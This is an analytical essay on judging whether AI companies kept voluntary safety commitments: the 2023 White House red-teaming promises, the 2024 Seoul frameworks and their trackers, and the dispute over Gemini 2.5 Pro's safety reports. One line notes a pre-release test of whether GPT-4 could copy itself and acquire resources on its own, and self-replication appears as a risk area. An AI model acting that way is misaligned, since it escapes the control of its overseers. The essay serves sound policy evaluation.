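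Another problem is that the promise covers only "unreleased AI model weights", according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, so the promise applied to those models only before release. It still applies to any models they keep private. A score of 0 based on a flagship model may therefore concern weights that the company has since released.

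The best verdict for most of the 11 is "cannot be determined". On bug bounties, a rater who found nothing could defend "not met", while accepting that this verdict will sometimes be wrong. The case for "not met" is even clearer on public reporting, because the companies promised to publish. Of the study's 225 zeros, 40 concern public reporting. Those 40 come closest to showing broken promises, provided the model was in scope and the search missed nothing.

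Wang and colleagues defend their rule partly on the ground that the commitments are public. They also consider it fair to rely on what companies publish, because each company then controls its own score. They accept that complete openness about security could help a thief, but point out that at least one company earned a yes on each of the three questions about weights, so other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

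These are good arguments for more disclosure, and they justify the 0 as a mark for transparency, but they don't make it good evidence of what a company does in private. Taking companies at their word also has problems. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers were looking for information shared beyond what was public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

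Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report on what they did for each promise about six months after making a commitment. They mainly want these reports to clarify whether a company changed its behavior because of the commitment, which none of the 30 questions covers.

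## Red-teaming before and after the White House commitments: old habit or new practice

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. Suppose a company has hired outside experts to attack every new model since 2021, promises in 2023 to hire outside experts, and carries on as before. It has met its commitment in full, even though the commitment has had no effect. An assessment should therefore judge separately whether a company does what it promised and whether it does so because it promised.

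The scores by Wang and colleagues cover only what companies did. That is enough for judging compliance, because the companies promised to do certain things, not to do more than before. A legislator choosing between another voluntary promise and a law also needs to know whether the last promise had any effect. After a year, MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming but could not tell whether the companies would have done it anyway, according to the summary in Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*

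To estimate the effect, a rater has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the promise. Nobody can observe that second outcome, so the estimate has to start from what the company was already doing before the promise.

### Red-teaming before July 2023

Several leading developers were red-teaming their models well before the first seven companies signed on 21 July 2023:

- February 2022: DeepMind researchers published a method for using one language model to write attacks on another.
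- August 2022: Anthropic described red-teaming by paid crowdworkers and released nearly 39,000 of their attacks.
- March 2023: OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-4 that more than 50 outside experts had helped test the model. One group, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources on its own.
- May 2023: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI agreed to a public test of their models at the DEF CON hacking conference, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023).
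- June 2023: Nvidia described its internal AI red team on its blog.

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for external red-teaming because of the DEF CON test, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The conference took place in August, as CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31* noted, and these four companies signed the commitments in September. The September group's only other red-teaming point went to Nvidia for the internal team in its June post. All five of the group's red-teaming points therefore rest on work done before the companies signed. They may have done more afterward, but the scores contain no evidence of it.

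Scale AI's point is doubtful for another reason. The company built the platform on which visitors tested other companies' models, and the organizers' announcement, quoted by Rappler, does not list it as a model provider. The announcement also mentions "participation from Microsoft", but Microsoft got no point for external red-teaming.

The July group earned its points for work done both before and after signing, and a publication date may not show when the work was done. Anthropic published its account of red-teaming with biosecurity experts five days after signing, but the project had taken about six months. Wang and colleagues accepted evidence from January 2023 onward, so a test from that spring counts as much as one from 2024.

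### What the promise added

The July text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, goes beyond this baseline. Companies promised to develop a red-teaming program that draws on outside experts for every major release within scope, whereas earlier they had chosen which models to open to them. They promised to give significant attention to five areas of risk, including self-replication. They also promised to publish their red-teaming procedures and the results of adversarial tests of a model's fitness for release.

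How much of the commitment was new depends on the company. OpenAI had already arranged a test for self-replication, so its new obligation was to keep paying attention to that risk in later models. For a company that had only attended a public hacking event, almost all of the commitment was new.

The September signatories promised slightly less than the July ones. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they agreed to give attention to the five areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Adobe, whose flagship model generates images, could reasonably decide that self-replication was not relevant. Wang and colleagues applied the July wording to every company and required full coverage, so some of the later signatories' scores of zero for coverage may reflect a requirement they never accepted.

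Both versions leave out what happens after the test. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the July text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore add every promised test without changing any of its releases. The text also does not specify whether outsiders must test the final version or may test an earlier one that the company then changes.

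### Early signatories and Forum members

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent across all eight commitments, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum and other companies was wider (74.4 against 40.7 percent). On red-teaming alone, the July group earned 12 of 21 possible points (57 percent) and the September group 5 of 24 (21 percent).

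These gaps come from almost the same comparison, because the Forum's six members are the July signatories without Inflection. They therefore give little basis for crediting either early signing or Forum membership. Inflection signed in July, did not join the Forum, and scored 36.7 percent, below the September average. Without it, the July average rises to 74.4 percent. One start-up is thin evidence, but there is no sign in its score that early signing helps by itself.

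All 16 companies in the study signed, so the gaps between early and later signatories could at most show the effect of signing two months sooner. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Earlier publications support this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind had all published work on red-teaming before anyone signed. The gaps probably have more to do with which companies signed first than with the effect of signing.

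The Forum is a harder case because it may be partly a result of the promise. All signatories had promised to set up or join such a body, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum five days after signing. If the promise led to the Forum and the Forum improved its members' testing, the promise deserves some of the credit. But five days is very little time to create an industry body, so the four companies had probably planned it beforehand, perhaps alongside the commitments.

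### Three tests for an effect

A promise cannot have started a practice that appears in a document predating it. Checking the dates takes little work and is often conclusive, as with the September group's red-teaming points. It cannot rule out that the promise made a company test more often or more thoroughly.

Any effect of the commitment should be most visible where it went beyond what companies already did. Only two of the 16 companies covered all five risk areas, and one of them, OpenAI, had tested for self-replication before signing. Five companies published the results of adversarial testing. All 16 described what their models can do, which, as Wang and colleagues note, the market already rewards. This suggests that the commitment did little to bring about new practices, although some companies may have done the work without publishing it.

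These figures were also measured only once, so they don't show how much each company changed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that Salesforce claimed to have improved its red-teaming and reduced toxic output in one feature. Salesforce scored 0 on red-teaming, but it may have changed more than a company that scored 3 out of 3 in 2024 and would have scored the same in 2022.

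Red-teaming might have spread after 2023 even without the White House commitments, because customers asked for it or models became more dangerous. To separate the commitments' effect from that trend, a rater can compare the change among signatories with the change among similar companies that did not sign. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The figures below are invented. They give the share of major model releases that outside experts red-teamed.

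| Invented example | Before the promise | After the promise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Other companies | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

A rater who looks only at the "after" column finds signatories 40 points ahead and may credit the promise with all of it. One who follows only the signatories finds a rise of 30 points. The difference-in-differences estimate is much smaller:

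(80 − 50) − (40 − 20) = 10 points

The calculation assumes that signatories would also have risen by 20 points if they had not signed. But signatories may have been growing faster or facing more demanding customers, in which case some of the 10 points would have come anyway. The promise may also have raised expectations for the whole industry. If it caused half of the other companies' 20-point rise, its effect on signatories was 20 points rather than 10.

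Companies may also act before they sign. The heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met the vice president at the White House on 4 May 2023, 11 weeks before the July announcement. If signatories increased their testing that spring because they expected to make a promise, the "before" figure would already include part of the effect. If the figure without that early increase were 40 percent, the estimated effect would double to 20 points.

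For AI, the most serious problem is that outsiders count the tests companies publish, and publishing is part of what the companies promised. Suppose the signatories had outside testers examine 80 percent of their releases all along, but published five of every eight tests before signing and all of them afterward. The share of releases with a published outside test would rise from 50 to 80 percent, even though testing had not changed.

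### Responsible Care, the best-studied comparison

The chemical industry is a case where researchers could run this kind of test on real data. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care program in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the 1980s.

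The program resembled the White House commitments. It had over 100 management practices, such as "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it did not specify how large the reduction had to be. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

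They found that the firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their industry. A single comparison of members with non-members would therefore have made the program look harmful even if it had no effect. With AI the bias probably runs the other way, because developers with established testing programs were among the first to sign.

King and Lenox also compared rates of improvement before and after the program began. In 1987–89, future members and non-members cut emissions at about the same pace. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was about 2 points higher. The difference-in-differences estimate is about −9 points a year. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only the overall fall could have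 presented the program as a success.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. In a separate analysis of 1990–96, members improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox describe the support for slower improvement as weak, and their models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions.

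They suspect that some firms joined for protection from public pressure and then made less effort. They also suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward non-members, which then cleaned up faster. If so, Responsible Care did reduce pollution, but it looks less effective when members are compared with non-members.

Later studies had mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. Their companion study found that members had far fewer accidents. A program can fail on one aim and succeed on another, which is a reason to test each part of a promise separately.

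By 2002 the industry had also replaced the program's old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to a reply to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, often by third parties. He added that a federal report had credited his work with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care.

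### What AI lacks

King and Lenox could run their test because of the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database that began in 1987. Plants above a certain size had to report their emissions every year, in the same units, whether or not their owners had joined the program. The data began two years before the program did. Companies reported their own figures, so King and Lenox considered whether members looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs would be "almost impossible".

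AI has no comparable record of testing for the years around 2023. Companies chose whether to publish a model card and what to put in it, and they counted tests in different ways. Wang and colleagues scored each signatory once, after it had signed, so they have no earlier scores and no scores for non-signatories to compare against.

As a rough substitute, researchers could apply the same three red-teaming questions to documents from before July 2023 and sort the later evidence by test date. Finding companies for comparison would be harder, because most of the leading American developers signed the commitments. Hugging Face took part in the DEF CON test without signing, but it is mainly a platform for sharing other developers' models. FedScoop found no public record that xAI had signed, but xAI was founded in 2023 and has no baseline. Mistral AI and Naver did not sign, but they made similar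 promises at Seoul in May 2024, which leaves about ten months for a clean comparison. With so few companies, one unusual case could change the overall result.

### A promise that prevents backsliding

A promise to do what a company already does can still be useful if it keeps the company from stopping. Red-teaming costs money and can delay a launch, so a company facing competition may be tempted to cut it. The White House commitments suit this purpose because the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulation covered the same issues.

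A commitment might keep companies from dropping a practice they already had. Two of the three tests would miss this effect, because the practice would predate the commitment and the parts the commitment added would show no change. Difference-in-differences could detect it. If the rate of red-teaming stayed at 50 percent among signatories but fell from 50 to 30 percent among similar companies, the estimated effect would be 0 − (−20) = 20 percentage points.

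There is little evidence that the promise worked this way. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In 2024, with the promise in force, it rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The company might have tested even less without the promise, but testers still had less time than they had for GPT-4.

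The change of president gave the companies an opportunity to drop their commitments. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI and Amazon talked about working with the new administration but didn't directly answer the question. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas even if the commitments disappeared. If he was right, the companies already had other reasons to do the work, such as customers' demands or fear of a scandal.

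## The Seoul commitments and their February 2025 deadline: published, partly met or followed

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. On that day anyone could check whether a company had published a document. Judging whether the document contained everything the company had promised to include took more work, and outsiders still have little way of telling whether companies follow their frameworks.

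### What the companies signed

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and xAI from the US.

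The text, which the UK government published, has eight numbered paragraphs:

- Risk management (I–V). Companies assess the risks of a model before deploying it, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below them. They also set out what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, and keep improving their methods.
- Accountability (VI). Companies follow paragraphs I–V and assign people and resources to the work.
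- Transparency (VII–VIII). Companies report publicly on how they are carrying out the first six paragraphs, and explain what part outsiders play.

The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds. The UK government highlighted this promise in its press release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate".

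The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, beginning with internal and external red-teaming. The list repeats the eight White House commitments almost one for one and has no deadline, so raters have focused mostly on the frameworks.

Under Paragraph VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share the details with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate". The company decides when either exception applies, and an outsider would need to see the withheld information to dispute the decision.

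These exceptions cover reporting on how a company carries out its commitments. The promise to publish a framework by the summit comes earlier in the text and has no exceptions. A company can therefore cite commercial secrecy to explain a missing test result, but not a missing framework.

Two other passages leave room for argument. Companies may change their approaches later if they publicly explain why. The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory whose best model is well behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier AI and so needs no framework, but this argument is weak because the company knew roughly where its models stood when it agreed to publish a framework.

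### Which companies published

The simplest check is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that lists the companies that have published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. It does not grade the documents and warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement.

In March 2025 the page listed twelve frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The others came from Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. MLex (2025) reported that both had joined the commitments on 7 February, three days before the summit, along with the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

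Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the original 16 companies published a framework, or 12 of 20 counting the late signatories. Calling MiniMax and 01.AI late on 10 February would be harsh, since they had signed only three days earlier. That reason no longer applied by December 2025, when METR still listed the same six companies as having no framework.

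The Seoul commitments are more likely than the White House ones to have changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, but the other seven of the ten published their first ones afterward. Some might have done so anyway, since Magic published its framework in July 2024, about seven months before it signed.

The total has barely changed since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, counts the same twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues, whose study mentions a policy released in February 2026, name the same six as missing. Twelve is therefore the best available figure for late 2026. It may be too low, because California's SB-53 now requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also give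 one to the EU's AI Office, though the public may not see it.

The frameworks themselves have changed much more than the count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 2.0 during the Paris summit and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. That same month, Axios reported that expert reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. A verdict on a framework therefore needs to include a date and a version number.

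### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked what the frameworks contained. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker splits the promise into five components and marks each as fulfilled, partial or unfulfilled. It also gives each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short on at least one component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The other six original signatories had fulfilled every component but got no better than a B-, so a company can evidently address every component and still have a mediocre policy.

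The "ten of sixteen" figure combines companies without a framework and companies that published an incomplete one. By METR's count, six of the original signatories, including IBM and Samsung, had no full framework. If The Midas Project treated IBM and Samsung as METR did, the ten are those six plus four companies that published an incomplete framework. The press release names Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks, alongside Mistral, which had not. The six without a framework are probably also the six that received an F.

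The standard for "fulfilled" was probably lenient on thresholds. The Midas Project found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Yet under the Seoul text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A strict rater could reasonably conclude that none of the sixteen companies had fully met paragraph II.

The tracker also had errors when it launched. Tyler Johnston, who directs The Midas Project, announced it on the forum LessWrong, and *All of tylerjohnston's Comments + Replies* includes some of the responses. One reader pointed out that the tracker had missed xAI's policy, which he had trouble finding himself, and that its entry for Google DeepMind left out an update to the company's framework. Before marking a company as having published nothing, a rater should at least check another list and ask the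 company.

Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called the tracker "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written" and, where there was evidence, on how companies had carried them out. His warning applies more to the letter grades than to the finding that a company had no framework, which anyone can check.

METR's December 2025 report gives a more detailed picture of the gaps. METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. Five of them correspond closely to what companies promised at Seoul:

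| Promise at Seoul | Closest element in METR's report | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Security for unreleased model weights | Model weight security | 11 of 12 |
| Changes to a model's behavior and other safeguards | Deployment mitigations | 12 of 12 |
| Not deploying a model that is too risky | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
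| Not developing a model that is too risky | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

Only six frameworks have conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's has conditions for neither. For the row on thresholds, METR looked for capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. The Seoul text also allows companies to base thresholds on estimates of risk or on safeguards, so a framework without capability thresholds may still comply.

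### How much a "partial" is worth

To turn marks like "fulfilled" and "partial" into a score, a rater has to decide how much credit a partial gets. With five components and a credit of *w* for each partial, the formula is:

Score = (fulfilled + *w* × partial) ÷ 5

In an invented example, Company A fulfilled three of five components and ignored two, while Company B fulfilled one and made a partial attempt at the other four.

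| | Fulfilled | Partial | Unfulfilled | Score if partial = 0 | Score if partial = ½ | Score if partial = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Company B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |

All three columns use the same evidence, but depending on *w*, Company B scores far below Company A, level with it or far above it. With *w* = 0 the score measures how many components a company completed, and with *w* = 1 it measures how many it at least started to address. Choosing one half is also a judgement, because it treats two partly completed components as worth the same as one completed component.

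Raters differ on how much credit to give a partial attempt. Before the Bletchley summit, 15 researchers scored company policies on 42 practices for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center in Cambridge, England. They scored each practice from 0 to 2, so a middle score was worth half. Stelling and colleagues give 25 percent when a framework "partially" addresses a criterion and 50 percent when it does so "moderately". At 25 percent each, partial attempts at four components would raise Company B's score from 20 to 40 percent. Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, which allow no partial credit.

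The Leverhulme researchers published their spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals change. Testing different scores is more useful than arguing over the correct value of *w*. If a company's rank depends on whether a partial score counts as a quarter or a half, the rank is not worth reporting.

Whatever the value of *w*, an average treats all components as interchangeable. A company that fully describes its tests, safeguards, staffing and reporting but sets no thresholds scores 80 percent, although nothing in its framework indicates which test result should stop a launch. Reporting the count of each mark avoids this problem. Companies A and B have both partly met their promises, but the counts show that A still has two components to write, while B has four to finish.

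The tracker's headline figure uses the strictest rule, which counts a company among the ten that fell short if it only partly fulfilled even one component. A company that fulfilled four components and partly fulfilled one is therefore grouped with a company that published nothing.

### One framework, four ratings

Meta's Frontier AI Framework shows how far ratings of one document can diverge. It is on METR's list, so Meta kept its promise to publish. METR also found all nine of its common elements in the framework, as it did for only five other companies. However, the Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had not fulfilled every component, which makes the commitment partly met. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 21 percent.

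METR checked only whether an element was present, and Meta's framework clearly says the company will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Johnston paid more attention to the qualifications. He objected that Meta promises to protect against hacking and theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which in his view leaves the company free to do whatever suits it.

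Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on level of detail. Meta got the highest score for risk modeling, 41 percent, because it describes specific scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It got only 15 percent for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Its total of 21 percent was the fourth highest in the study.

A journalist could accurately report that Meta met its Seoul commitment, partly met it, or scored 21 out of 100. A tracker entry would be most useful if it recorded separately that Meta published a framework, that the framework's contents were incomplete, and that its quality was low by an outside standard but above the industry median.

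### Two ways of grading quality

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a method for grading the frameworks before most of them existed. The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators, and six grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The criteria assess whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company can be expected to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. These three groups of criteria roughly match the three parts of the Seoul text.

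The first group has two criteria, credibility and robustness. Credibility is about whether there are good reasons to believe the framework would work. A grader checks for a clear causal story, from the threat through the test to the safeguard, that evidence and expert opinion support. Robustness is about what happens if the company has got something wrong. A grader looks for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests of the framework itself and regular revisions. A company could do well on credibility and badly on robustness if its plan is sound but depends on a single test catching every dangerous model.

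Alaga and his co-authors did not grade any company. They suggested three ways to use the rubric: a survey of outside researchers; a Delphi study, in which graders discuss their reasons and can then revise their grades; or an audit by someone with access to confidential information and key staff. They acknowledge that many criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighboring grades apart. The rubric also doesn't weight its seven criteria, although they are unlikely to matter equally.

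Stelling and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions. Each of their 65 criteria has a checklist and a weight, and they give a quotation and a reason for every score. Two people did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call it aspirational.

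By that standard every framework is weak. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51 percent, the score a company would get if it copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. A company with the median score could therefore nearly triple it by copying commitments that its competitors have already made, but would still satisfy only about half of the benchmark.

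| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low top score for analysis matters most for the Seoul commitments, because this area includes defining how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. This supports The Midas Project's finding that thresholds were vague throughout the industry. Companies have less excuse for weak governance, because they could adopt practices from other industries, such as internal audits and a dedicated risk officer.

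The detailed method still depends on judgment. The researchers admit that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not sharp, and crossing it doubles the score on that criterion. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent. SaferAI would know what the criteria reward, so G42's framework could deserve its score on paper and still be a poor guide to how G42 compares with others in practice.

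The letter grades and percentages also can't be converted into each other. Anthropic got the top result from both The Midas Project and SaferAI, but The Midas Project's B- suggests a fairly good policy, while SaferAI's 34 percent suggests a very poor one. The two groups graded different versions of the policy, and SaferAI's was from May 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from their different standards, since SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, compared the companies with nuclear operators.

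### Whether companies follow their frameworks

In paragraph VI of the Seoul text, companies promised to follow what they had set out. METR records that a document exists, The Midas Project mainly checks its contents, and SaferAI grades its wording. None of these assessments can establish that a company ran its tests as written.

Anthropic publishes an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul. It reports, for example, that it has identified thresholds for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The account helps readers find the relevant policy, but it is a self-report, and having a threshold doesn't show that anyone compared a particular model with it.

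Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks. It does not require outside assessment, so a company that wrote that no outsider checks its adherence would have fully complied with the paragraph.

Of the three methods that Alaga and his co-authors suggest, only an audit could establish whether a company followed its framework. An auditor could request the dated record of each required test for each model and check that the test came before the decision it was supposed to inform. Without access to those records, a rater can only compare the framework with what the company publishes at each launch. This sometimes reveals a clear breach, as with xAI's Grok 4 and its missing model card. More often it leads to an argument about dates and definitions, as it did in 2025 with Google's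 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

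## Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025: dating the tests and the reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without any safety results. It published a first model card 22 days later and its first dangerous-capability results 34 days after the release. That August, 60 UK lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, but it requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A rater therefore needs to know when Google ran its tests as well as when it reported them. Google's reports are dated, but it has published almost no dates for the tests. On this evidence, Google partly met the commitments in the two paragraphs on transparency, and outsiders can't determine whether it met the one on assessing risks.

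### The dated record

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release |
| 3 April | 9 | A Google executive tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because the release is experimental |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card |
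| 28 April | 34 | Google adds dangerous-capability results to the card |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card for a newer version of the model |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | The lawmakers' letter appears, and Google names outside testers to TIME |

Accounts differ on some of these dates and details. The release post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), offered the model to users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and to Gemini Advanced subscribers. It gives benchmark scores but does not mention safety tests. The activist group PauseAI, in its timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, says the model was free for anyone from the day of release, while TIME dates the rollout to all free users a few days later. Both could be right if anyone could use AI Studio. Either way, the model was public before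 3 April.

PauseAI dates Google's assurance about pre-release testing to 9 April, when it appeared in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), but Google had first sent it to Nolan and Kahn a week earlier.

TIME reports that the first model card is eight pages long, while Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report six. TIME's count is correct, because Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a cover, dated 16 April, and seven numbered pages.

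TIME and PauseAI both date the next update to 28 April, but this is harder to check because Google replaced each version of the card with the new one at the same web address. The following version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), from 9 May, has 17 numbered pages, the same length TIME gives for the April update.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, writes that the technical report came out "months after the full version was released". But the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers versions up to one labeled 06-17. If it appeared in late June, it came out about three months after the first public version but soon after the last one it covers.

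### Google's defense

Google argued that it had tested the model in time, that the March release was only experimental, and that outsiders had taken part in the testing. When critics said in April that Google had reneged on its commitments, a spokesperson called this "inaccurate".

In its statement to Fortune on 2 April, Google referred to internal evaluations "conducted before the model was released". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch the next day that safety tests had already taken place. In the first card, Google wrote that evaluations and red-teaming "were held prior to release". These statements are consistent, but all come from Google and none gives a test date.

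Doshi also said there was no card because Google first releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a card when the model goes into production. There is a reasonable case for this approach, since a trial can reveal problems that internal tests miss, and writing a full report on every trial version would take up safety staff's time.

But this trial was hardly limited, since Google had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's interview, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The Seoul text has no exception for experimental models, although it doesn't define deployment. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the lawmakers signed, argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

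A footnote in the May card further weakens the defense. In it, Google says the model it called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April was the experimental version of 25 March. Google therefore published no card for the model in March because it was experimental, then published one in April under the model's new name.

Google made the third argument in August, when a spokesperson said that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March, although a reader could easily take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested it before release. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers.

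### Paragraph I: assessing risks before deployment

Under paragraph I of the Seoul text, companies assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of this paragraph by publishing its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro almost a month after the model's release and by not mentioning external testing in that report. PauseAI had already made this charge in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, before a protest on 30 June.

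The charge is wrong as stated. Paragraph I is about assessing risks, and a company that assesses a model in February, releases it in March and reports in April has still assessed it before release. A late report falls under paragraph VII, on transparency.

Late publication could still be evidence of late testing. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested in April that Google might not have finished its tests before release, or even by the time of the first model card. Alternatively, he said, Google might have finished testing but held back the results until the model was available to all its users.

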